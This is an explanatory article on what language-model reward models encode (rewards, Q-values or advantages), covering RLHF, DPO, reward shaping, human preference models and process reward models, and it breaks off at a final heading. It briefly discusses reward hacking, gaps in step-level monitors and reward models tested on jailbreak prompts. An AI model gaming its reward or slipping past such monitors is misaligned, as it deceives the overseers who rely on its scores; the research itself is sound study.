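# What language-model reward models and implicit rewards encode: rewards, Q-values or advantages

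## What do reward, Q-value and advantage mean when a model writes text?

A reward model scores text from a language model, and higher scores are meant to indicate better text. Developers use these scores late in training, after the language model has learned to predict text from the web. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model on the comparisons, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), doesn't use a separate reward model, but a comparable score can be calculated from the language model's own probabilities.

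Both scores are called "reward", a term from reinforcement learning. In that field, a number attached to an action can be what the action earns immediately (the reward), the success expected after the action (the Q-value), or how much the action changed that expectation (the advantage). For the same few words of text, these numbers can differ widely, and they need to be handled differently.

### Text generation as a series of decisions

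Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. The standard description of such a process in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, in which an agent in some state takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) applies this description to language models. The state is the prefix (the prompt plus the tokens written so far), the action is the next token, and the policy, or rule for choosing actions, is the language model. The transition is certain because the new state is the old prefix with the chosen token added.

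As a result, almost all states are new. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a ten-token response can take 10^50 forms, so any learned score has to generalise to prefixes absent from its training data. Pan and colleagues think this helps explain why merely rewording a text can change its score a good deal.

The reward usually comes only at the end of the response. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), every token gets a reward of zero except the last, whose reward is the score for the whole response. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) uses the simplest version, where a checker gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

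The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole response. Many applications of reinforcement learning discount later rewards. Language-model training almost never does, and Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the reason: the score concerns the response as a whole, so there is no principled ground for weighting its tokens by position. Write s for a prefix, a for the token or step that comes next, s′ for the longer prefix that results, and r(s, a) for the reward. The other quantities are then:

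- V(s), the value: the expected future return when a given policy continues from s
- Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′), the Q-value: the expected future return after choosing a at s
- A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s), the advantage: how much better a is than what was expected at s

V(s) is also the average of Q(s, a) over the tokens the policy might choose, so the advantages at any prefix average to zero. Unlike the reward, V, Q and A are all defined relative to a policy that finishes the text.

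### A worked example

Suppose a small language model has to multiply 17 by 24, and half of its attempts end in the right answer, 408. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, so the value of a prefix is the model's chance of reaching 408 from it. One attempt takes three steps, each counted as a single action, and then states an answer. In this invented example, the chances of success after the first, second and third steps are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2.

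| What the model writes | Reward | V before | Q | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: "We need 17 times 24." | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Step 2: "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68." | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| Step 3: "340 + 68 = 398." | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Answer: "398" | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

The reward column doesn't show where the mistake is. The Q column tracks the chance that the attempt will end in a correct answer. It is 0.2 after the mistake, rather than zero, because this model sometimes corrects itself before giving an answer. The advantage column shows how much each step changed that chance. The restatement left it unchanged, the useful split raised it, and the bad sum lowered it a lot.

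The advantages add up to −0.5, which is the return (0) minus the value at the prompt (0.5). The sum always equals this difference when transitions are deterministic, because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. If the model had recovered and answered 408, the last advantage would have been +0.8 and the total +0.5.

A stronger model that nearly always rechecks its sums might, given the same three steps, have a 0.95 chance of success after step 2 and a 0.9 chance after step 3. The advantage of the faulty step is then only −0.05, although the arithmetic error is the same. Q-values and advantages measure a step's consequences for a particular policy, so a wrong step can have a high Q-value and a correct step can have a low one.

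People training a model don't see such a table, only the attempt and its return. A tutorial paper, *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), describes a common estimate of a token's advantage, which is the return of the whole text minus the value of the prefix before that token. For the failed attempt above, this gives −0.5, −0.5, −0.8 and −0.2, so the good second step is penalized. The errors average out over many attempts, but the estimate from any single attempt is noisy. Methods that train no value model give coarser estimates. Lambert explains that they compare a response with other responses to the same prompt and give all its tokens the same advantage, which here would be about −0.5 for both the good step and the bad one. Working out which tokens or steps caused the outcome is called the credit assignment problem, which Pan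 and colleagues attribute to rewards that arrive only at the end.

### Where the scores come from

An explicit reward model is usually a language model with a small extra output head, which turns the model's internal state at the last token into one number. Its training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that people preferred. To connect numbers with choices, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, under which the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference of their scores:

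P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A score difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a difference of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over the pairs, which pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's. The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to both scores changes neither.

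For mathematics and other multi-step work, a process reward model scores each step of a solution. Its training labels may mark a step as correct, neutral or wrong, or may record how often attempts that continue from it succeed. An outcome reward model, despite its name, commonly estimates at every token the probability that the response will end in a correct answer. Trained perfectly on attempts by the small model above, it would return 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 after the three steps, which are the values at those points. Lambert notes that outcome reward models and value functions are similar but get their training targets from different sources. An outcome reward model learns from a fixed set of labelled solutions, whereas a value function usually learns from fresh attempts by the current policy and changes along with it.

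Once a reward model exists, the optimiser could simply push its score as high as possible, and this tends to go badly. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden switches of language and tidy reasoning with wildly wrong answers among the symptoms. The standard remedy is a penalty for leaving the reference model, which is the model that training starts from. Training then maximises the average of

r(x, y) − beta × log(probability of y under the trained model / probability of y under the reference model)

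where beta sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for it. It keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

Their own method, DPO, starts from the same preference pairs and the same penalty. It replaces the reward model's score with the implicit reward, which is beta times the log of that probability ratio, and trains the language model directly with the Bradley-Terry loss. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the implicit reward is exactly the sum of one score per token. Nobody asked the annotators about individual tokens, and this decomposition doesn't establish what the token scores measure, but there is a theoretical case for calling them advantages.

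### Changing a reward without changing the goal

Learning from sparse rewards is slow, so engineers have long added extra rewards along the way, a practice known as shaping. These extra rewards can encourage the wrong behaviour. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and gains 100 at a goal to the right. If each move to the right also earns 3 points, a loop of one step right and one step left earns a net point, so circling forever earns more than reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm had a similar problem in 1998, when their simulated cyclist, rewarded for riding towards the goal but not punished for riding away, went round in circles near the start.

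Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the paper behind those slides, found which additions are safe. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add to the reward of each transition

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, equal to 1 for language models. The optimal policy stays the same. In the bicycle example a move to the left now costs the 3 points that a move to the right gained, and the loop stops being profitable. The proof rests on the fact that shaping lowers every Q-value at a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions there is untouched. The paper also proves a converse: apart from rescaling the rewards, any other kind of change can make a worse policy optimal in some environment.

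If the potential is the value function, the shaped reward is r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s), which is the advantage. The advantage can therefore legitimately replace the reward it came from, and it moves the credit earlier, to the steps responsible for it.

A Q-value equals r(s, a) + V(s′), without the subtraction of V(s) that gives the advantage. If Q-values were used as rewards, the failed attempt at 17 × 24 would total 1.5, while a response consisting only of the correct answer, "408", would total 1. Repeating step 2 would add another 0.8 each time, if the chance of success stayed at 0.8.

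### Why whole responses hide the difference

RLHF has mostly worked with complete responses, where the distinction between reward, Q-value and advantage matters little. If the entire response is treated as a single action, there is no future return to add, so Q equals the reward. The value of the prompt is the average reward over the policy's responses, and the advantage is the reward minus that average. If two responses to a prompt have rewards 0.9 and 0.4 and the average is 0.6, their advantages are +0.3 and −0.2. The difference between the responses is 0.5 in both rewards and advantages, and the Bradley-Terry model depends only on that difference. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally in their DPO paper that two reward functions that differ only by an amount fixed for each prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy.

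The constant does matter when someone compares scores across prompts. A reward of 0.4 may be good on a hard problem and poor on an easy one. An advantage keeps that relative standing but discards the absolute level.

Within a response, the three quantities can differ. After step 2 in the table, for example, the reward is 0, the Q-value is 0.8 and the advantage is +0.3. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) observe in *From r to Q* that the original derivation of DPO relies on the Q-value being equal to the reward, which no longer holds when each token is an action. They also point out a mismatch in ordinary RLHF, which treats the whole response as one action when learning the reward but then optimises the language model token by token.

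In conversations and tasks with several turns, reward and Q-value can differ even for a complete response. A clarifying question may receive no reward itself but make the eventual answer much better, so its Q-value exceeds its reward. The next prefix is also no longer certain, because a user or a tool supplies part of it. V(s′) in the formula for Q therefore has to be averaged over the possible user or tool responses, and the model should not get credit for a jump in value after a lucky search result. *VAGEN* (2025), a training method for agents that work with images over many turns, therefore estimates advantages for both turns and tokens. It assigns each turn's advantage to the turn's last token, then works backwards through the turn to calculate an advantage for every token.

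### What depends on the reading

In training, the effect of confusing these quantities depends on how they are used. Policy-gradient methods, the usual reinforcement learning methods for language models, raise or lower each token's log-probability in proportion to a weight. Lambert lists both the Q-value and the advantage as valid weights. Both give the same update on average, because subtracting a quantity that depends only on the prefix doesn't change the average, but the advantage gives a less noisy update. Using a Q-value as a reward to be summed over steps, however, changes the training objective.

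That opening is one route to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Another route exists because V, Q and A all depend on a policy. A score fitted to one model's continuations predicts how well that model will do, but optimising against the score changes the model, so the prediction may no longer hold.

A monitor could track either the predicted chance of success or the advantage of each step. Lambert mentions flagging a response when the predicted chance of success at any token falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, this alarm would go off after step 3 of the multiplication and stay on. An alarm for large negative advantages would go off at step 3 and identify the faulty sum. But if the chance of success were only 0.05 at the prompt, no step could lower it by more than 0.05, so the advantage alarm would not go off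 even though the attempt was almost certain to fail.

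## What does a reward model trained on human preferences learn?

The quantity a reward model learns depends on what annotators compare when they choose. The Bradley-Terry model converts a difference in scores into a probability of choice, whatever the scores measure. The fitted model therefore returns rewards if annotators compare immediate rewards, and something closer to a Q-value or an advantage if they compare expected future outcomes. The training code and the name "reward model" are the same in either case. Researchers have proposed three accounts of what people compare.

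### Three accounts of a comparison

The accounts come from work on games and simulated robots, where annotators compare short clips of behaviour called segments. A segment starts in state s₀, contains n actions and ends in state sₙ, often before the task is finished. Each account gives a segment a different score.

Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised the partial return in 2017. It is the sum of the rewards inside the segment, Σ r(sₜ, aₜ), and ignores everything before and after. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed regret instead. On their account people favour the segment that departs less from the best possible decisions, so its score is the negative of its regret, which is the sum of its optimal advantages:

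Σ A∗(sₜ, aₜ) = Σ [Q∗(sₜ, aₜ) − V∗(sₜ)]

The star means that the quantity is calculated assuming optimal decisions from then on. When transitions are deterministic, the intermediate values cancel and the sum becomes Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V∗(sₙ) − V∗(s₀).

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) uses the "bootstrapped return", which is the return so far plus the future return the annotator anticipates, Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(sₙ). V is the annotator's own estimate and may be wrong.

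An example from Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, separates partial return from regret. An agent on a grid pays 1 for every move until it reaches a goal. Two segments start in the same cell and last two moves, but one heads towards the goal and the other away from it. Suppose that the goal is five moves from the start:

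| Score | Towards the goal | Away from the goal | Predicted share of people choosing "towards" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 | 50% |
| Negative regret | 0 | −4 | 98% |
| Return so far plus anticipated value (if V is correct) | −2 − 3 = −5 | −2 − 7 = −9 | 98% |

The regret of the bad segment is 4 because each wrong move adds 1 and undoing it adds another 1. Partial return can even favour the worse clip. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, one car is speeding towards a brick wall when its clip ends, while a second car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The scrape is the only penalty inside either clip, so the car heading for the wall has the higher partial return.

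Regret and bootstrapped return can differ when outcomes depend on luck. Buying a lottery ticket is usually a poor decision, even if the ticket wins. Regret reflects this because Q∗ averages over the possible outcomes, whereas the bootstrapped return includes the winnings.

The bootstrapped and regret accounts also treat mistaken beliefs differently. A chess player who cares only about winning tends to choose a clip in which the opponent loses a queen. Under the bootstrapped account, V includes the value of taking the queen, and r includes only the reward for winning. The regret account doesn't represent the annotator's beliefs separately. Marklund and Van Roy describe a person who wrongly thinks that a grid wraps around, so that stepping off the left edge is a shortcut to treasure on the right. A learner that knows the true map and interprets this person's choices as regrets will infer a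 large reward at the left edge. In a simulation on a 5 × 5 grid, Marklund and Van Roy fitted r and V together and recovered the same reward from two artificial annotators, only one of whom believed in the wrap-around. The error fell to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, after about 15,000 comparisons.

If we assume optimal continuation, a mistake in text can receive no penalty when it appears. In the failed attempt at 17 × 24, an optimal continuation would correct "340 + 68 = 398" before giving an answer. If extra length doesn't reduce the reward, the faulty sum therefore has an optimal advantage of 0, and the entire loss of 1 falls on the final "398". An annotator who expects the model to continue as it usually does would give the sum a lower score as soon as it appeared.

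### The evidence from people

In a 2022 paper, Knox and colleagues tested how well partial return and regret explain human choices. Participants learned a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid, in which a van gains 50 points at its destination, loses 50 if it hits a sheep, and loses small amounts for road surfaces and roadblocks. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

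The regret model had an average loss of 0.57 on held-out choices, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin flip. These losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people made. Regret describes the choices better than partial return, but neither model predicts individual choices well. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, people's choices still correlated, at about 0.3, with the change in value between the start and the end of a clip. This is more direct evidence that people were looking beyond the end of the clip. Marklund and Van Roy point out an earlier sign of this in the work of Christiano's team, whose fitted rewards partly reflected future rewards.

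The delivery experiment is decent evidence that people anticipate later outcomes, but its participants could see the whole map and knew every payoff in dollars. Annotators of chat responses lack this information and may not think about later turns at all, so the experiment provides little evidence of how far ahead they look when judging an essay or a medical answer. It also did not compare regret with an account that allows for mistaken beliefs, and Marklund and Van Roy's own experiment used simulated annotators.

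### An advantage used as a reward

Most developers fit their models as if people compared partial returns. Knox and colleagues (2024) work out what this procedure learns if people compare regrets instead. The procedure fits a function g of single steps so that the difference in Σ g between two segments matches the log-odds of choosing one over the other. The loss doesn't require g to be a reward. If the log-odds are differences in summed optimal advantages, g becomes the optimal advantage with enough data, and the developers then use it as a reward.

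Mistaking an exact optimal advantage function, A∗, for a reward doesn't change which actions are optimal. In every state, the best actions have an advantage of 0 and all others have a negative one. An agent that receives A∗ as its reward can therefore never collect more than 0 in total, and it collects exactly 0 by always taking a best action. This makes the optimal value of every state 0, so the new Q-value of an action is just its immediate reward, A∗(s, a), which is highest for the actions that were optimal before. The discount factor no longer matters, because the future value it multiplies is 0.

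This is potential-based shaping with V∗ as the potential. Marklund and Van Roy prove that using the advantages of any fixed policy, optimal or not, as rewards also preserves the ranking of all policies. The result requires that the advantages reflect how the environment actually behaves, so it can fail if an annotator has false beliefs about the environment.

Using an advantage as the reward can also speed up learning. Knox and colleagues ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates Q-values by trial and error, in 100 random grid worlds. They compared three rewards: the true one, the exact optimal advantage, and an advantage learned from 100,000 synthetic preferences based on regret. The agents learned faster with either advantage than with the true reward, because feedback on a move arrived immediately. Taking the action with the highest learned advantage, without any reinforcement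 learning, did better still, because Q-learning had to relearn information that the advantage already contained.

Contrastive preference learning, which Joey Hejna and colleagues introduced in 2023, builds on this observation. It expresses the optimal advantage as a constant times the log-probability that a policy gives to an action, and substitutes this into the regret model of choice. Fitting this model to preferences then trains the policy, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning stage.

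A learned advantage is an estimate, so its maximum may not be 0 in every state. Comparisons between segments of equal length can't correct this, because adding the same constant to every step doesn't change the predicted choices. Using such an estimate as a reward can bias an agent towards ending a task early or never ending it.

### Chat training under the two readings

Knox and colleagues apply their argument to the training of ChatGPT, Llama 2 and similar chat models. Annotators for these systems compare replies to the same conversation, so one step is a whole turn rather than a token. Training raises the score of each reply without adding the scores of later turns, which amounts to a discount factor of 0 between turns.

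If the score is a reward, the choice to maximise only the current turn's score is arbitrary. Suppose a user's request is ambiguous. A guess earns 0.4 and ends the conversation, while a clarifying question earns 0 now and leads to a reply that earns 1. A policy that maximises the current turn's reward will guess. The comparison data can't determine the discount factor, because when each segment is one turn long, every discount factor predicts the same choices.

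The practice makes sense if the score is an optimal advantage. The question then has an advantage of 0 and the guess −0.6, so the best-scoring reply at this turn is also best for the conversation. Knox and colleagues emphasise that the algorithm is the same under both readings and only its justification changes. The readings would lead to different algorithms if developers summed scores over turns or collected comparisons of longer stretches of dialogue.

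This is a good argument that the advantage reading makes existing practice coherent, but it isn't evidence that the annotators judged replies by their advantage. If they judged only the helpfulness of each reply, they would prefer the guess, and the resulting chat model would be short-sighted for the reason that the reward reading implies.

### When the score is a value function

*Learning Optimal Advantage* starts from regret. Starting from anticipated value gives a different quantity. In Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, people choose by the return so far plus anticipated value, while the learner assumes partial return and attaches its fitted reward r̂ to states. Each comparison is between two single transitions from the same state, one leading to s₁ and the other to s₁′. The reward at the shared starting state cancels, so the person is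 really comparing V(s₁) with V(s₁′), and the best fit satisfies

r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₁′) = V(s₁) − V(s₁′)

Their Theorem 2 follows from linking such comparisons. If data is unlimited and chains of comparisons connect all the states, the fitted reward equals the value function plus a single constant. With longer segments, the fitted reward is a mixture of reward and value.

An exact advantage is safe to use as a reward, but a value function may not be, because it can reward an agent repeatedly for staying in a promising state. Marklund and colleagues construct a three-state environment in which adding even a small amount of value to the reward produces the worst possible policy.

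The condition about connected states fails for text. Each prefix has only one immediate predecessor, so comparisons of single next tokens link it only to its siblings, the prefixes that extend the same text by a different token. Each group of siblings therefore has its own constant. If the constant is 0, the score is V(s′), which equals the token's Q-value when the token itself earns no reward. If the constant is −V(s), the score is the advantage. Both fit the comparisons equally well. Which one a trained network comes closer to depends on how it generalises between prefixes, and the theorem doesn't determine this.

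The three accounts mostly agree about complete responses to the same prompt, where the difference between reward, Q-value and advantage also disappears. If both responses finish the task, all three accounts predict the same choices, as Knox and colleagues note for partial return and regret. The choice of account matters for multi-turn conversations and for comparisons of unfinished text or individual reasoning steps. It also matters when someone reads a score halfway through a response from a model trained only on finished ones, because the training data don't directly constrain that score.

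### What the score becomes when annotators disagree

The discussion so far has assumed a single annotator with one set of goals and expectations. Real datasets pool the choices of many people, and the reward model's input doesn't include who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. It includes the annotator's identity, the instructions they received and anything else that affected the choice but isn't an input to the model. Annotators' different expectations about how a conversation will continue would also count.

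They prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. The Borda count of a response is its chance of beating another response drawn at random, averaged over the hidden context. (The proof assumes unlimited data, uniformly random pairs and a model flexible enough to assign any score.)

Their example is a college-admissions chatbot that could mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose that 20% of users have low incomes and gain 10 from hearing about it, while the other 80% lose 1 because it is irrelevant to them. Mentioning the grant then benefits users by 1.2 on average. But 80% of the comparisons favor the response that doesn't mention it, so with only these two responses, the reward model scores the mention 1.39 lower, since σ(1.39) is 80%. The comparisons don't record how strongly each person preferred one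 response to the other.

When annotators disagree, the reward model's score need not match the average of their rewards, Q-values or advantages. Those averages reflect how much each person gains or loses, which a Borda count generally doesn't. The score still ranks responses by average utility if the disagreement is random noise with the same distribution for every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover even this ranking from comparisons alone. Annotators may also have an incentive to misreport their preferences, a known weakness of Borda voting.

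They looked for the effect in a public dataset from Anthropic, in which raters judged half the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of these prompts. The figure was 4% for a model trained on the harmlessness half and 25% for one trained on both. But the harmlessness model judged helpfulness on ordinary prompts no better than chance.

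To address this, the team predicts a range of scores for each response instead of one number. A response that is both very helpful and very harmful gets a wide range. Ranking responses by the bottom of the range cut the jailbreak figure from 25% to 13% in the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

### What trained reward models contain

The theorems describe what a perfect learner would extract from ideal data. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied what real reward models contain. They used ten well-ranked open reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. Because a one-word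 answer is a complete response, the test can't distinguish rewards from advantages, but it does show which answers the models score highly.

Two models from the same developer gave quite different results. The one built on Gemma scored variants of "love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code.

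The researchers took their human ranking from a website where about 12,500 users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts from Wikipedia. On Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the reward models agreed with the human ranking at 0.29 on average and with one another at 0.55. The users were not a representative sample and answered a slightly different question from the models, which may account for some of the gap between models and humans. But the models also disagreed a good deal with one another, even though they all scored the same items in answer to the same question.

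Some differences from the human ranking are disturbing. Visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd out of some 7,500 items, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. Christian and colleagues suspect that terms for identity groups appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected responses of the training data. If so, the reward model would penalise the term itself, even in harmless contexts.

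The scores also didn't simply reverse when the question changed from the best thing ever to the worst. Non-committal answers such as "depends" scored highly on both questions. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, even after allowing for how positive the words were, although the number of models with a significant effect ranged from two to eight out of ten depending on the question. Preference data give no obvious reason to reward a word for being common, but ordinary language-model training does, so the researchers suspected that the reward models had inherited this tendency from the models on which they were built.

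In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) followed this up with word lists that psychologists use to measure agency (such as "success" and "capability") and communion (such as "love" and "friends"). Across 27 positively worded versions of the question, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The same split appeared in the probabilities of the Llama and Gemma language models before any reward training.

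Christian and colleagues also expressed the comparison between two language models as an implicit reward, treating one as the reference model and the other as the trained model. They weighted the log-ratio by each token's average probability because rare junk tokens would otherwise produce enormous ratios. With a small Gemma model as the reference and a small Llama model as the trained model, "Freedom" scored highest of about 85,500 shared tokens and "Love" scored second lowest.

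They then trained their own reward models from the two starting points with identical data and settings. On a dataset of 77,000 preferences, the gap between the models was widest at the start, narrowed over about the first third of training, and then levelled off without closing. In runs on a second dataset, reducing the difference took roughly 100,000 preferences or more. That figure isn't a general threshold, since reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from both others after 100,000 preferences. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models showed a striking gap after more than 630,000, possibly because that team's method deliberately preserves features of the original language model.

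Knox and Marklund's results assume that comparisons cover every relevant state many times. A hundred thousand pairs cover only a tiny fraction of the almost unlimited number of possible prefixes, so the reward model's outputs for the rest depend on the original language model. The original model probably also determines the constants that separate a Q-value from an advantage, since comparisons would not determine them even with full coverage.

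## Do process reward models score correctness or future success?

A process reward model is trained on a label for every step, so its scores for unfinished responses have a target, whereas comparisons of finished responses barely constrain such scores. But researchers define that target differently. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) uses the term for a model that predicts whether a step is correct, and notes in a footnote that other researchers use it for something like a value function. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) defines the score as the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the steps so far. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the model estimate whether a step is "useful or correct".

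Correctness is a property of the text, whereas future success also depends on which model writes the rest. Future success is V(s′), which equals the step's Q-value because only the final answer earns a reward. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) attaches correctness to prefixes, because it makes little sense to ask whether a step that builds on an error is itself correct. A prefix that contains an error then stays wrong however it continues, but its value can rise again if the model fixes the error.

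### Four ways to label a step

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems. OpenAI released the labels as PRM800K. A step is neutral if it is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and positive if it also makes progress towards the solution. Any other step is negative. The labellers saw the right final answer but no worked solution. The labels used for training stop at the first negative step.

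The trained score estimates the probability that a careful person would accept the step. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores to score a whole solution. Each score is conditional on the earlier steps being correct, so by the chain rule of probability the product estimates the chance that the solution contains no error. The word "progress" in the instructions makes the score depend slightly on future success, but the best-performing version counted neutral steps as positive, which removes that dependence. Using this score to choose among many candidate solutions solved 78% of 500 held-out problems.

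Correctness has several definitions. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes a rule under which annotators also reject a step that makes the right answer unreachable unless the step is revised. The rubric in *VersaPRM* (2025) accepts a logical step that leads in the wrong direction. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses the proof checker Lean and marks the first step that lacks a justification, even if the step is true. In one of its examples, the checker rejected sound mathematics because the formal translation misnamed a library lemma. The same step can get different labels under these definitions, but none refers to how well a particular model would finish the solution.

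To avoid the expense of human labels, *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. A language model called the completer writes several continuations from the step, and software checks their final answers. The soft label is the fraction of continuations that are right, and the hard label is 1 if at least one is right and 0 otherwise. *Math-Shepherd* used a completer with 7 billion parameters and eight continuations per step, on about 440,000 solutions.

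A soft label is a noisy estimate of V(s′) for the completer. If the true chance of success is 0.5, the share of eight continuations that succeed has a standard error of about 0.18. Li and colleagues therefore train on the number of successes and have their model predict both a success probability and how reliable that prediction is. When they used it to choose among 16 solutions, average accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than with a model trained on the shares.

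Hard labels, which Math-Shepherd's developers used for their main experiments, measure something else. If the completer succeeds from a prefix with probability V, the chance that at least one of N continuations succeeds is

1 − (1 − V)^N

and a perfectly trained model would return this number. With eight continuations, a V of 0.1 becomes 0.57, 0.3 becomes 0.94 and 0.7 becomes more than 0.999. The ranking of prefixes survives, but differences between promising prefixes almost disappear. As N grows, the label comes to record only whether the completer can ever succeed. Wang and colleagues compared hard labels with human ones for 160 steps from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, agreement was 86% at four continuations and declined with more, probably because a single success is enough to turn a wrong step positive. *Training Data Efficiency in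 Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the same binomial model to show that positive labels resting on few successes are the least reliable.

Some developers save computation by using binary search to find the first step from which every continuation fails. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes this method. The search assumes that if a completer fails from one prefix, it will also fail from all later ones. Correctness follows that pattern because a prefix with an error stays incorrect as steps are added, but a value can rise again after a later step.

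Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labeled each solution 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 if it was not. Their model, called a verifier, learns to predict that label after every token, so even the correct opening steps of a solution with a wrong final answer get the label 0.

This looks crude, but the loss is lowest when the prediction at each prefix equals the average label there. If ten sampled solutions share an opening and three of them end correctly, the best prediction after that opening is 0.3. This is why an outcome reward model estimates a value, in this case for the model that wrote the solutions. Cobbe and colleagues themselves call theirs a token-level value function. Long prefixes almost never repeat, so in practice the network has to average over similar prefixes,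 with one outcome for each instead of Math-Shepherd's eight. The token-level verifier learned slowly at first but ended up better than one that made a single prediction at the end of the solution, which soon overfitted. (Implicit process reward models also need only outcome labels, but take their step scores from probability ratios.)

In *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, Li and Li (2024) train a model called PQM to rank the steps of a solution by Q-value. They define Q as the log-odds that the solution will end correctly if an optimal policy continues it. They assume that this policy usually follows a correct step with another correct step, and that it succeeds more often from a correct prefix than from a wrong one.

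The chance of success after a correct step is then a weighted average of a higher number (the chance if the next step is also correct) and a lower one (the chance if it is wrong). It must therefore be below the chance after the next correct step. The same argument makes the chance fall from one wrong step to the next, and the whole solution has the order

later wrong steps < first wrong step ≪ prompt < first correct step < later correct steps

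For each correct step c, the loss contains the term

−log [ e^Q(c) / (E + W) ]

Here E is the sum of e^Q over c, every correct step before it, and the prompt, whose Q is set to 0. W is the sum of e^(Q + ζ) over the wrong steps, where ζ is a margin that the developer chooses. The loss falls when correct steps score higher than earlier correct steps and well above the wrong ones. It ignores the order among wrong steps because the training data label every step after the first error as wrong.

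PQM's labels come from Math-Shepherd, so "correct" means that some continuation succeeded. Its scores rank steps but don't measure their success rates. Every prompt gets a Q of 0, which corresponds to a 50% chance of success whether the problem is easy or hard, and the gap between correct and wrong steps depends partly on ζ. PQM still works well for choosing solutions. Given 128 attempts by Llama-3-70B-Instruct at each of 500 competition problems, it chose a correct one 51.4% of the time, compared with 39.8% for an ordinary classifier trained on the same data.

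Li and Li also prove that classification is a special case of their framework. If correct prefixes always continue correctly and wrong ones always continue wrongly, the chance of success is 1 after a correct step and 0 after a wrong one, the same as a classifier's labels. The proof is sound, but its condition rules out later mistakes and corrections, which are what make correctness and future success differ. The condition is also odd for an optimal policy, which would fix a mistake if it could. Li and Li tested their weaker assumptions with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in place of the optimal policy. Its success rate was generally above 0.5 after correct steps and below 0.15 after wrong ones, so this model rarely recovered from errors.

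### Where the two readings part

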